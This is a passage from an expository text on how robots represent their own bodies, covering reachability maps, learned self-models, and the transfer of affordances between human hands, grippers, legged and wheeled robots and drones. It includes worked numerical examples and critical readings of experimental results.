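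*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger experiment, which collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, with between 6 and 14 robot arms working at a time. The arms started out identical, but their fingers wore down into slightly different shapes, and their cameras were in slightly different places. The network received an image of the scene before the gripper entered it, a current image, and five numbers that described a proposed movement. None of these numbers described the fingers or identified the arm.

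However, the gripper was visible in the current image, and the network had to locate it to predict anything useful. The image also showed any visible wear on the fingers. The robot checked its progress two to five times a second. Each time, it used the network to evaluate dozens of possible movements and followed the one with the best estimate. It could therefore correct for an odd finger or a displaced camera by watching where its gripper went, without a stored measurement of either.

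If a network's input doesn't include the gripper, only new attempts can correct its estimates after the gripper changes. The bin-picking robot keeps making such attempts. Suppose the soft pads on its fingers wear out and a grasp that has worked a hundred times starts to fail. After one failure, the grasp ranks below every untried one, and the robot will try those instead if it can. But the old successes still count, so the system would drop the grasp altogether only after 48 failures in a row. By then, nearly a third of the grasp's record would come from attempts with worn pads, and the system couldn't distinguish those from the earlier ones.

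## How does a robot represent what is within its reach?

The bin-picking robot stores no description of its finger pads, but its arm is easier to describe. Engineers usually know the length of each part of the arm and how far each joint turns, so they can calculate where the hand can go. Robots therefore use an explicit model of their own body most often for reach. Some robots now learn that model by moving and recording what happens.

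### A map of where the hand can go

To make a reachability map, a program divides the space around the robot into small cells. For each cell, it tests which hand positions and angles the joints allow, then stores a score. Walter, Külz and colleagues (2026), in *RAM*, credit Franziska Zacharias and her colleagues with the first such maps, in 2007. The program needs a description of the robot, such as the standard file of parts and joints that *Reuleaux* (2017) uses.

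Consider an arm that moves only in a flat plane, with a 40-centimetre upper arm and a 30-centimetre forearm. If the elbow bends by an angle β away from straight, the distance *r* from the shoulder to the hand satisfies

*r*² = 40² + 30² + 2 × 40 × 30 × cos β = 2500 + 2400 cos β.

With the arm straight, *r* is 70 centimetres. Suppose the elbow bends only one way and stops at 120 degrees, where *r* is 36. If the shoulder can turn all the way round, the hand can reach any point in a ring between 36 and 70 centimetres from the shoulder. The arm reaches a cup 50 centimetres away by bending the elbow 90 degrees. A cup 75 centimetres away is too far, and one 25 centimetres away is too close because the elbow would have to bend 141 degrees.

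The angle of the hand matters too, since a gripper may fit round a mug from only one side. When our arm reaches the cup 50 centimetres away, its forearm always arrives at 53 degrees to the line from shoulder to cup. If a program tests 36 directions, ten degrees apart, and accepts any within five degrees of the hand's angle, only one direction passes and the cell scores 1/36. If we add a wrist that can turn the hand 90 degrees either way without changing its position, the arm can manage 19 of the 36 directions, and the score rises to about 0.53. *HERON* (2026) describes a score of this type, the fraction of evenly spread hand poses that the robot can reach.

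Counting how often random joint angles bring the hand into a cell would be a worse way to score it, because cells near the outer edge of the ring would score too high, although the arm is nearly straight there and has little freedom to move. Bending our arm's elbow from 0 to 20 degrees brings the hand only one centimetre closer to the shoulder, whereas bending it from 80 to 100 degrees brings it more than eight centimetres closer, so random angles put the hand near the outer edge disproportionately often.

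A robot on wheels can use the map in reverse to find where to park. To reach a cup in a fixed place, it should park with its shoulder between 36 and 70 centimetres from the cup. Programs calculate these inverse maps in advance too, so the maps are quick to consult but omit any obstacle that appears later, such as a box in front of the cup.

Walter, Külz and their colleagues trained a network to replace such maps. Given a description of an arm and a pose for the hand, it estimates whether any joint angles would produce that pose without the arm hitting itself. They trained it on 30 billion examples from 30,000 simulated arms. On arms it hadn't trained with, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on reachable and unreachable poses) was 84 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for an earlier method. The training labels were only about 87 per cent accurate, so the network could hardly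 have done much better. It mostly erred by classifying unreachable poses as reachable.

### Touch, vision and tools

A reachability map covers where the hand can go, but a robot that works near people also needs to anticipate what is about to touch it. Psychologists use the term "peripersonal space" for the space just around the body, where we handle things and things can touch us. In *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues distinguish the brain's representation of this space from the body schema, its representation of the body's structure and posture. They review attempts to build both into humanoid robots with cameras for eyes and, in some cases, artificial skin.

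Suppose a humanoid robot has touch sensors on its forearm, and people repeatedly move a ball towards the arm. When the ball gets within five centimetres of one sensor, contact follows in 18 of 20 cases. At 20 centimetres, contact follows in 6 of 20, because the ball often changes direction. The robot can store 0.9 and 0.3 as the chances of contact at these distances, and keep a separate record for each sensor. Since it measures distance from the sensors, the zone where it predicts contact moves with the arm.

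The robot can't calculate how far the ball is from its forearm using its cameras alone. The cameras show where the ball is relative to the head, so the robot also needs the angles of its neck and arm joints. Even a record of touches therefore depends on some model of the body, whether engineers supply it or the robot learns it.

As we saw, a tool affects both people's judgements of reach and their arm movements. Nguyen and colleagues note a suggestion that the representation of nearby space expands *because* the body schema does. They also mention a tool that the body schema can't include, the computer mouse, whose on-screen pointer isn't physically connected to the hand. The representation of space can still change, since using the mouse has regular effects where the pointer is.

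Holding a stick changes a robot's reach in a way that is easy to calculate. If a stick adds 20 centimetres to our arm's forearm, the outer edge of the ring moves from 70 to 90 centimetres. But the inner edge also moves, from 36 to 46, because the elbow still stops at 120 degrees. The hand alone can reach a cup 40 centimetres away, but the cup is too close for the tip of the stick. So a robot can't allow for a tool just by adding the tool's length to its maximum reach.

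### A robot that works out its own shape

All this assumes that somebody has measured the arm. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) built a robot that had to find out for itself how its parts fitted together. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, an angle sensor on each joint, and two tilt sensors in its main body. The robot began with random guesses at a self-model, which is a model a robot uses to predict where its body will be and how it will move.

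The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 candidate self-models, each with its own arrangement of limbs, and adjusted them to fit the recording. Next, it searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most. If some predict a tilt to the left and others to the right, a single trial will count against one group. The robot made that movement, the program revised the candidates, and the cycle repeated until the robot had made 16 movements. The program then used the best candidate to find a way of walking in simulation, and the robot tried it on the floor.

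The final model had the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 of 30 when the robot made random movements instead of informative ones. The robot moved forward when it used the gaits from its best model, though not exactly as far as the model predicted.

After the robot lost the lower part of one leg, it repeated the process, starting from its best model. The task was easier this time because the program considered only changes in the size of the limbs, not in how they were connected. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and the robot's estimate was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with about 5 for random movements. The robot then found a new gait that compensated for the short leg.

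### Learning the body from video

In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) replaced tilt sensors with five depth cameras, which measure distance, placed around a robot arm that moved at random. A network learned from nearly 8,000 pairs of joint angles and three-dimensional shapes of the arm to estimate how far any point in space would be from the arm's surface at given joint angles. An estimate of zero means the point is on the surface.

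To touch a ball, a program looks for joint angles at which points on the ball get estimates near zero. To avoid a box, it checks whether the arm would touch the box on the way. In 100 simulated tasks that combined the two, the model found 95 paths it classified as collision-free, and 92 of them were.

The team then unplugged one of the real arm's motors, so its joint stayed at 90 degrees and the arm's shape no longer matched the prediction. To find the cause, the program searched for the joint angles that would produce the shape the cameras showed. It inferred about 90 degrees for the same joint whatever the commands were, which identified the unplugged motor.

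In a second test, the team extended the arm's reach by attaching a plastic stick to its end. This time the inferred joint angles matched the commands but the shape was still wrong, so the program diagnosed a change in the body, one of the only two diagnoses Chen and colleagues had given it. The network adjusted to such changes after about eight minutes of further training on 50 new examples. The network then represented the stick as part of the arm, with no record that it was a tool.

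Later systems need less equipment or give more exact results. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) reports self-models that two four-joint arms learned from video of their own random movements. That method relied on a clean white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) added steps to remove noise and separate the robot from its surroundings, and tested the method in cluttered, noisy scenes. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) gives the usual practical reason for this work, which is that a hand-built model becomes less accurate as the robot is damaged or worn.

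Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, point out that a model can fit the images well and still be wrong about the joints. A smooth cylinder looks the same as it spins about its long axis, so a video of it won't show that a joint has turned. Their method therefore uses separate measurements of the hand's position, and it produces an explicit axis for each joint instead of leaving the joints implicit in a network. On a real six-joint arm, it predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for the standard model of the arm after calibration.

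A robot can also recover from damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides the research into self-modelling and methods that search directly for commands that work. A robot with a shortened leg might try different gaits and keep the fastest, without estimating the length of the leg. So we know that Bongard and colleagues' robot had a self-model because the program produced one, which the researchers could compare with the robot, and not because the robot recovered.

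### Asking a language model what the robot can reach

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can usually recognise a cup and describe where it is. But the picture may not show the measurements that determine whether a particular robot can reach it. In *PhysVLM*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about the robot's reach as a second picture. A program first calculates where the robot's joints allow its hand to go. It then checks each point in an image from the robot's depth camera against this result and covers everything out of reach in grey. The model receives this map, the ordinary photograph and a question, such as whether the cup is within the robot's reach.

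Zhou and colleagues tested the model on questions about four simulated arms and two real ones. The model had not been trained on the real arms. They also trained versions that received a plain depth image, or nothing, in place of the map.

| Extra input | Score, real arms | Score, simulated arms |
|---|---|---|
| Reach map | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Depth image | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| None | 54.2 | 58.8 |

A correct answer earned five points and an incorrect answer earned one, so the scores aren't percentages of correct answers, and a model that got everything wrong would still score 20. If no answer earned anything in between, a score of 74.8 would mean that about 69 per cent were correct, and 58.8 would mean about 49 per cent.

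The map helped more than depth alone did. It also raised the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, from 57.0 to 61.3. But the map already contained the calculated reach, so the model only had to find the mug and check whether it was covered in grey, and even with simulated arms it often failed. It learned something closer to reading a map of reach than to judging reach.

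The map mattered most in planning. When every object was in range, GPT-4o succeeded in 75.9 per cent of tasks and PhysVLM in 69.2. When some were out of range and the robot had to move closer first, GPT-4o fell to 35.8 per cent and PhysVLM only to 48.4.

Later systems mostly use other software to measure reach. *PhysV2A* (2026) uses a vision-language model to mark relevant regions of a scene but checks reach using the robot's geometry. In *RoboWits* (2026), engineers write the workspace limits into the model's instructions and tell it to check them before attempting any manipulation. *HINT-VLM* (2026) concerns a related affordance, whether a humanoid robot can push an object out of its way. A vision-language model makes a general prediction from the image, and a statistical correction learned from the robot's own attempts adjusts the prediction to that robot.

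Without such help, vision-language models (VLMs) do badly. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine of them on steering a simulated human body using only first-person images and a text history. The body's legs and feet collided with something in 28 to 45 per cent of steps. In one run, its arm knocked over a chair that had been in full view a few frames earlier. The researchers concluded that "No current VLM perceives its own body", but acknowledged that the set-up was partly to blame, because the models received no signals from the joints or from contact. A person without proprioception would also have trouble moving, as Ian Waterman did.

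Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, gave a vision-language model a body model to consult before acting. The system, KnowBody, can check separately whether the arm could hold a pose and whether it could reach that pose by a continuous movement. For writing, it works out where the hand must go to put the tip of the pen on the paper. If the pen points straight down and its tip is 12 centimetres below the hand's reference point, that point must stop 12 centimetres above the page.

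KnowBody stores the shape of the robot's fingers permanently and the position of the pen's tip as a temporary attachment. If the pen slips in the robot's grip, only the stored position of the tip changes. Chen and colleagues' arm would have had to relearn its own shape in that case.

KnowBody also uses its body model to interpret past experience. Suppose it recorded that its fingertips stopped two centimetres short of an apple and the apple didn't move. If new measurements show that the fingers are half a centimetre longer than the model specified, then the gap was only one and a half centimetres, though the apple still didn't move. KnowBody recalculates such gaps from its original observations and tests any rule based on them before using it again. The bin-picking robot cannot reinterpret its past successes this way.

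With KnowBody, a robot arm completed 12 of 16 trials in which it had to place a toy duck in a box, push an apple, write a digit or pour water. The same vision-language model without KnowBody completed 4. There were few trials, and the experiment compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the body model.

### Whose body is it?

Suppose an engineer installs the same reachability map in two robot arms of the same make, Left and Right. We need a reason to say that the copy in Left represents what Left can reach, rather than what Right can reach or what arms of that make can reach in general.

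One possible reason is a label. The network that Walter, Külz and their colleagues trained takes a description of any arm as input, so only the description makes its output about Left. A label can even include a change in the robot's body. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026), the network that predicts how a damaged robot will move receives a description of the damage in words. But a label can make a model represent any body, including one that nobody has built. If Left received a correctly labelled model of itself that had no influence on its movements, it would resemble Perry's shopper, who looks at his own reflection and doesn't connect it with what he is doing.

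Wiring is more promising. If a map decides which commands go to Left's motors, then any error in it will make Left miss. That gives us some reason to say the map is wrong about Left, even if the engineer copied it from Right. But by this test, any map would count as being about Left as soon as someone installed it there. As with the animal whose signal comes on at 75 centimetres, we could also say that the map correctly describes an arm with certain dimensions and that Left is using the wrong map.

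Learning from movement would help decide between these descriptions, but only if the sensors record the right body. If Chen and colleagues had recorded Left's joint angles while their cameras pointed at Right, and both arms had received the same commands, the network would have learned Right's shape. If someone had then unplugged one of Right's motors, the network would have adjusted to the damage, and Left, though undamaged, would have started to miss its targets. In the real experiment, the researchers prevented this by aiming the cameras at the arm and discarding everything outside a fixed boundary, so the robot didn't have to identify its own body among the things in view.

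Bongard and colleagues' robot needed less help of this kind. Its sensors were in its joints and trunk, so they couldn't have recorded another robot's movements, just as proprioception informs each of us only about our own limbs.

The best case for calling a model a robot's own is that it is wired to the robot's body and learns from what that body does. The model selects a command, the body moves, sensors record the movement, and the model changes if its prediction was wrong. If the same body is involved at each step, the model can be about that body without a label. The four-legged robot meets this condition almost completely, and Chen and colleagues' arm meets it as long as the cameras stay where they are. KnowBody meets it in part, because it revises some of its measurements after the robot has moved, but engineers supply the basic layout of the arm. PhysVLM's map doesn't meet it, because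 repeated failed attempts to reach a mug would not change the map's grey area.

A system that chooses between robots by their reach has to record which reach belongs to which robot, though each robot can use its own arm without that record. If one robot reaches up to 120 centimetres and another up to 180, the system needs the record to choose the right one to fetch a cup from a shelf at 150. *Embodied RAG++* (2026) describes a system that assigns jobs partly by how high each robot can reach. An ordinary program compares the heights, and the system chose the right robot and object in 90 or 100 per cent of cases, depending on the language model it used.

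## What happens when an affordance was learned from a different body?

Robots often learn affordances from another body, usually a human one. People have labelled large collections of images with what they could do to the objects in them, and the internet has many videos of hands opening drawers and lifting lids. Both are much easier to collect than 700 hours of failed grasps. But they record what a human hand can do, and a robot with a gripper may not be able to do the same.

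### Learning from pictures and videos of people

The UMD Part Affordance Dataset, published in 2015, contains images of 105 tools with labels for seven affordances. An annotator who labels the outside of a mug "wrap-grasp" means that a hand could close round it. The annotator doesn't have to pick the mug up, and the label doesn't include the size of hand needed.

*Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues, 2023) describes VRB, a network trained on first-person videos of people handling objects. For each video, a program finds the first frame in which a hand touches an object, marks the points of contact, and follows the hand's path from there. It then transfers the points and path to an earlier frame, before the hand comes into view. The network learns to predict both from this earlier frame, so a robot can use it in a kitchen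 with no people in it.

Bahl and colleagues kept only where to touch an object and which way to move afterwards. They didn't copy the whole movement of the hand because human and robot bodies differ too much, and a robot's own software can usually work out how to get its gripper to a given point. They consider the resulting affordances "agnostic to the morphological differences across robots". Some later methods predict more. *VLAff* (2026) learns where to touch, how to grasp and how to move from the same videos. *RoboPCA* (2026) predicts both the contact points and the hand's pose at contact, and still holds that affordances transfer naturally from people to robots.

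However, leaving the hand out of the data doesn't remove its influence. If a woman in a video closes her hand round a wide mug, the contact points are on its sides, where a narrow gripper can touch the mug but not grasp it. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that affordances inferred from demonstrations describe only the possibilities somebody observed, not every action that would work for a robot. Giving the robot fingers doesn't solve the problem either. *FSAG* (2026) describes a persistent gap between human hands and multi-fingered robot hands, and therefore predicts a separate contact region for each finger.

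A robot can correct such affordances by trying them. In some of the experiments by Bahl and colleagues, the robot used VRB's predictions, learned from human data, only as a starting point, which kept it from exploring at random. It tried the predicted actions, ranked the results and made later attempts more like the best ones.

### Human labels on a robot's gripper

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, measured how much human and robot labels differ. They used 2,137 virtual objects and 13 actions, including grasping and pushing in various directions. Five annotators painted the places where a person would touch each object. The researchers simulated a two-jaw gripper and used its contact points from successful trials as the robot's labels.

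The human regions were generally larger. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the area in both regions by the area in at least one, which gives 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they share no area. The overlap was a little above 0.3, and it fell below 0.2 when they counted only the strongest parts of the robot's region. The regions also differed in shape. People tended to mark one continuous surface, whereas a two-jaw gripper needs two small patches on opposite sides.

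They then trained a network, ART, to turn the human labels for an object into robot labels, and tested it on a real arm with 12 objects and four kinds of action. Each method had 480 trials. The table's figures for the four objects that weren't in the training data are averages of the published results.

| What the robot used | Success, all 12 objects | Success, four new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, unchanged | 58.3% | 58.1% |
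| Network trained without human labels | 70.8% | 58.8% |
| Network that converts human labels | 86.5% | 89.4% |

On the new objects, what the network had learned from the robot's simulated trials with other objects worked no better than the human labels, but combining the two succeeded in nearly nine trials out of ten. So human labels contain a lot that a robot can use, if they are adjusted to its gripper.

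ART makes this adjustment for a single gripper. Its input includes the object's shape and size and the action, but nothing about the jaws, because they were the same in every simulated trial. Zhang and colleagues leave a version for different grippers to future work.

### A robot in 21 numbers

Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a network that does receive information about the gripper. They simulated the same model of robot arm with two different grippers, one that opens to 85 millimetres and another that opens to 140.

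The researchers started from the UMD dataset's labels for two affordances, "grasp", as when someone holds a tool by its handle, and "wrap-grasp". They placed each object in 200 positions on a virtual table, and the robot tried every labelled point from five directions. A trial succeeded only if the gripper made contact at that point, closed without a collision and lifted the object stably. A point kept its human label if at least one of the five trials succeeded; otherwise, they relabelled it as background.

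These trials could remove a human label but not add one. For example, the narrow gripper might have been able to lift a wide mug by pinching its rim, but if nobody had marked the rim as graspable, the robot never tried it, and the network learned to classify the rim as background.

The network receives 2,048 points from the object's surface and an embodiment descriptor, a list of 21 numbers that describes the robot's body. Four describe the workspace: the arm's farthest and nearest reach, and the hand's lowest and highest positions. Five describe the gripper, including its widest and narrowest openings and the length of its fingers. The other twelve are the lower and upper limits of the arm's six joints.

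The descriptor affects how the network processes the object's shape. The network works in three stages, which produce 320, 640 and 1,024 features, each a number that reflects some aspect of the shape. At each stage, a small additional network turns the descriptor into two numbers for every feature, γ and β. If the feature's value is *h*, the main network replaces it with

γ*h* + β.

Suppose one feature has the value 2 wherever the surface belongs to a cylinder about nine centimetres across. For the wide gripper, the additional network might produce γ = 1 and β = 0, which leaves the value at 2. For the narrow one it might produce γ = 0 and β = 0, so that later stages no longer receive this sign of a wrap-grasp. (A real network's features are rarely so easy to interpret.)

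Yaseen and colleagues' examples include three mugs whose bodies are about 93, 81 and 92 millimetres wide. A person can close a hand round any of them, so all three get the same human label. The wide gripper can also close round all three, but the narrow one fits only the 81-millimetre mug. Gibson's condition for the five-inch and ten-inch cubes applies here too, with the gripper's widest opening in place of the hand's span, but the human label doesn't include that opening.

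Their feasibility table also lists the two larger mugs as impossible for the narrow gripper to grasp in any way, although the gripper might well hold them by the handle. The table is based on simple rules about width, not on the trial results.

### How much did the descriptor help?

The network with the descriptor did only slightly better than one without it. Yaseen and colleagues scored both by overlap with the correct regions, and the average for the two affordances was 1.18 percentage points higher with the descriptor. For wrap-grasps alone, the score rose from 64.32 to 65.12 per cent. Two copies of the same network trained from different random starting settings might differ by that much.

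The gain is smaller than we might have expected. A network without the descriptor must be wrong about the 93-millimetre mug for at least one gripper, as with the earlier mixed data from two grippers, but most of the objects don't distinguish the grippers. Of the 13 in the feasibility table, only three can be picked up by one gripper and not the other: the two larger mugs and a large can. Both grippers can pick up a fork, for example, and neither can pick up the pitcher. If the whole gain came from those three objects, and all 13 counted equally, it would be about five points on each of the three.

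Even that seems low for objects on which one gripper succeeds and the other fails. The descriptor also helped less with wrap-grasps than with ordinary grasps, which is odd because the grippers differ most in wrap-grasping.

In a second experiment, Yaseen and colleagues trained a separate model on each gripper's labels and tested it on the other gripper. On wrap-grasps, the model trained with the narrow gripper scored 26.63 per cent and the one trained with the wide gripper scored 63.26 per cent. They attribute the narrow-gripper model's low score to a lack of successful wrap-grasps in its training data, because the narrow gripper can't close round most of the objects. The wide gripper's trials cover more cases, though some of these don't apply to the narrow gripper.

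This is plausible, but it isn't clear that the two percentages can be compared directly. According to the caption of the results table, each model's predictions were checked against the other gripper's labels, so the two scores would be based on different labels. That would be hard to square with another result. When the model trained with the wide gripper marked a point as suitable for a wrap-grasp, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time. Checked against the narrow gripper's labels, it should often have been wrong, for example by marking the 93-millimetre mug. The results make more sense if both models were checked against the wide gripper's labels. Either way, the model trained with the narrow gripper missed almost three quarters of the correct wrap-grasp points.

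The second experiment doesn't test the descriptor, because a model trained with one gripper is given the same 21 numbers throughout and can't learn what any of them means. The first experiment is only a weak test. Yaseen and colleagues say their two robots differed only in how wide the gripper opened, so 20 of the 21 numbers never changed. A single digit, 0 for narrow and 1 for wide, would have given the network the same information. There is no evidence that the network learned how the width matters rather than learning two separate cases. A third gripper that opened to 110 millimetres would be a good test, since it should be able to close round all three mugs.

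Yaseen and colleagues conclude that taking the robot's body into account in this way is "not a modelling choice but a physical necessity". The mugs show that a correct prediction has to depend on the gripper, but this doesn't mean that the network needs a description of it. Engineers could instead train a separate network for each gripper, as Murali and colleagues did, or check the width of the object afterwards. Yaseen and colleagues expect the descriptor to help more when robots differ more. That may well be right, but their experiments can't confirm it because, as they acknowledge, they used only simulation and two similar grippers.

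### A million arms

Training a network on many different bodies can make it learn how a robot's body affects its control, instead of memorising a few cases. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested this idea with about 1,000 simulated robots learning to move around, and found preliminary evidence that training on more bodies improves control of new ones.

*OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the idea much further with arms. A program generated random designs and kept those that didn't collide with themselves and could reach typical grasping positions. Only about 1 in 250 passed both checks. Even so, the researchers collected just over a million successful movements, in which about 800,000 different arms picked things up, placed them, and opened and closed things.

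OmniAct is a policy, a network that turns what a robot senses into movements. Its description of the arm lists each joint's type, current angle and connections to other joints, along with its position and axis as measured from the robot's camera. These measurements matter because the same elbow may be useful in one scene and in the way in another, depending on where the table is. The description changes as the arm moves, unlike the 21 numbers that Yaseen and colleagues used.

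In simulated tests with new arms in new rooms, OmniAct succeeded in 63.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 57.9 per cent for the best competitor. On a real arm that it hadn't trained with, it completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials. A competitor that had trained on that kind of arm completed seven, and the others completed none. The real arm had an unusually long final section, which OmniAct sometimes stretched out horizontally before turning the gripper to reach distant objects.

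That movement would be hard to explain if OmniAct had learned one way of grasping and repeated it with every arm. The scores are weaker evidence about the description itself, because the competitors also differed from OmniAct in other ways, and 20 trials is a small number.

### Stairs for legs, ramps for wheels

Robots that walk and robots that drive can share much of what they learn about getting around, since both should avoid walls and head for the goal. But a record of a four-legged robot climbing stairs is a bad example for a wheeled robot.

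*VAMOS* (Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by splitting the system in two. A vision-language model, trained on recordings from several robots, proposes paths from the camera image. Then a small affordance model, trained in simulation for one particular robot, estimates how likely that robot is to get across each point in a given direction. A path's score is the lowest score of any point on it, so a path with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.1. To move the system to a different robot, engineers keep the first model and replace the second, along with the software that drives the motors.

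The researchers tested this where a staircase and a ramp led up to the same floor. Without the affordance model, a wheeled robot following the shared model's proposals tried the stairs in four of ten runs and failed each time. With the affordance model, it tried them only once, and its success rate rose from 60 to 90 per cent. The four-legged robot Spot reached the top in every run, but it took the stairs in eight runs with its affordance model and in four without. The wheeled robot's improvement is only three runs out of ten, but both robots' choices changed in the directions we would expect from their bodies.

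Another option is to describe the robot in words. *NaviTrace* (2025) tests whether vision-language models can draw a suitable route on a photograph for a person, a legged robot, a wheeled robot or a bicycle. The instructions describe the wheeled robot, for instance, as behaving like a wheelchair and unable to use stairs.

In *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*, Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) give their network, CAT, ten scores for each robot, one for each type of terrain. A vision-language model produced these scores from sample photographs and a description of the robot. CAT's descriptor therefore lists what the robot can probably cross, without giving its leg length or wheel size. This is closer to scaling by ability than by size, although the abilities are a model's guesses. Training then corrected some of these guesses using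 recordings of moving robots.

Capezzuto and colleagues tested CAT on scenes from NaviTrace for which people had drawn different routes for wheeled and legged robots. Replacing the wheeled robot's ten numbers with the legged robot's raised the average score of the legged routes by 14.2 per cent and that of the wheeled routes by only 2.8 per cent. The wheeled routes should change less, since a robot with legs can generally cross flat ground too.

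They also replaced the ten numbers with uniform ones. On the usual test, which measures how well the network picks out the path a robot actually took, the score went from 0.945 to 0.950, so removing the information did no harm. All the recordings in that test came from one wheeled robot. A second test measured whether the network rated ground suitable only for the robot in question above ground suitable only for the other one. The full version scored 0.567 for the wheeled robot and 0.540 for the legged one, and the uniform version scored 0.543 and 0.517.

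An average over easy cases can therefore hide whether a network uses its descriptor, and Yaseen and colleagues' 1.18 points may understate how much their descriptor helped with the larger mugs. But guessing would score 0.5 on the second of these tests, so even where the body mattered most, CAT only slightly favoured the right ground. On real robots it did well at simpler tasks. Spot followed a forest route without a collision in all 10 trials, and a wheeled robot kept off a staircase in 7 of 10. In the other three, CAT had marked the stairs as unsafe, but the planning software routed the robot across them anyway.

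### Working out the body from movement

A description of a robot's body is useful only while it is correct, and picking up a load can make it wrong in seconds. A drone that picks up a parcel, for example, needs more thrust to stay in the air. Even if it has no scales to weigh the parcel, it can work out its new total weight from how it moves.

Suppose the drone's mass is 1 kilogram and its propellers push upwards with a force of 12 newtons. Gravity takes away 9.8 metres per second squared, so the drone should accelerate upwards at 12/1 − 9.8 = 2.2. Instead, its sensors show an acceleration of only 0.2. If *F* is the force, *a* the acceleration and *g* gravity, the drone's mass is

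*m* = *F* / (*a* + *g*) = 12 / (0.2 + 9.8) = 1.2 kilograms.

A controller can infer from a drone's recent movements that the drone is carrying, say, 200 grams. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers in which one part estimates features of the drone from these movements and another uses the estimates to choose commands. A network with a memory might do something similar without estimating the mass separately, because the drone's recent responses to its commands already contain the information.

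A wrong estimate of the drone's mass can still work for flying it. Suppose there is no parcel, but the propellers are worn and produce only 10 newtons when the controller commands 12. The acceleration is again 10/1 − 9.8 = 0.2 m/s², so the controller again estimates 1.2 kilograms. To hover, it commands 1.2 × 9.8 = 11.8 newtons. The worn propellers produce five sixths of this, or 9.8 newtons, which is what a 1-kilogram drone needs. The error would matter only if the estimate were used for something else, such as reporting the parcel's weight.

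According to Konstantaropoulos and colleagues, earlier controllers of this kind adapted only to changes that left a drone's motors in the same places. They wanted one controller for drones with six motors in almost any arrangement, including lopsided ones, so they gave it numbers that specify how each motor's thrust makes the drone accelerate and turn. The controller learned much better from these numbers than from a list of the drone's mass, dimensions and motor angles, though that list would have been enough in principle. After five minutes of training in simulation on drones weighing between 20 grams and 2 kilograms, it flew three very different real drones without further training.

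### Absorbed, supplied or inferred

As before, *x* is what the robot senses, *a* is the action it tries and *b* is its body. These systems account for *b* in three ways.

1. **The body is absorbed in the weights**, the adjustable settings of the network. The network computes *f*(*x*, *a*), and *b* affects only the examples it trained on. Baxter's network and ART work like this.
2. **The body is supplied as a description** *d* that someone can replace. The network computes *f*(*x*, *a*, *d*). Yaseen and colleagues' network, OmniAct and CAT work like this.
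3. **The body is inferred from the robot's own movement.** Another part of the system, or the network's own memory, turns a record *m* of recent commands and their results into an estimate *e*(*m*), and the network computes *f*(*x*, *a*, *e*(*m*)). The drone that weighs its parcel by flying is an example.

Suppose an engineer replaces a robot's narrow gripper with the wide one, and the robot then has to pick up the 93-millimetre mug. If the body is absorbed in the weights, the robot will keep rejecting the mug until it has trained with the new gripper or someone installs different weights, as with the affordance models in VAMOS. The variation test would lead us to expect this, because the gripper has changed.

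If the gripper's maximum opening is supplied to the network as an input, the engineer changes that number from 85 to 140 millimetres, and a network that has learned to use it will immediately accept the mug as graspable. If she forgets to change the number, the robot will not detect the mistake. If she changes the number without changing the gripper, the robot will try to close its 85-millimetre jaws round a 93-millimetre mug.

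A robot that infers its body doesn't rely on her memory, but it must first move in a way that reveals the change. Waving its arm might show that the new gripper is heavier, but not how wide it opens. To find that out, the robot could open the jaws fully and read the sensor on them. By contrast, merely swaying seems to help people with blocks under their feet.

Engineers can combine the three, because different parts of a body change at different speeds. The lengths of an arm's sections may stay the same for years, so a network for that arm can absorb them. A factory might swap grippers once a week, which leaves time for somebody to update a description. The weight of the object the robot is holding changes with each pickup, too often for anyone to enter each new value by hand.

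## Do robot affordance systems refer implicitly to themselves?

A robot can take account of its body in any of these three ways without referring to it. Whether a grasp predictor refers to the robot that uses it depends first on whether its outputs have content, so that the outputs themselves can be correct or mistaken. If they do, it also depends on whose body that content concerns.

Nobody seems to have published work applying Campbell's notion of causal indexicality to robots that learn affordances. Seuchter, who develops the notion at length, applies it to animals and people. But a few philosophers and computer scientists have asked related questions about machines.

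### Robots and the word "I"

The closest idea in AI research is probably deictic representation, which Philip Agre and David Chapman proposed in 1987. An agent using it represents things through its own relations to them. In an example from *Lifeworld Analysis*, a driver thinks of a flashlight as the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car, not as FLASHLIGHT-13. The "I" in this label needn't correspond to anything in the agent, because if the flashlight is always in the same place, a habit of reaching there is enough to find it.

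Seuchter connects Agre's idea with a distinction that Brian Cantwell Smith drew in 1986. A representation is self-relative if its significance depends on the subject but no part of it stands for the subject. It is self-referring if it refers to the subject explicitly. Seuchter describes self-relativity as implicit reference to oneself, so whether robots "refer implicitly to themselves" depends partly on what we count as reference.

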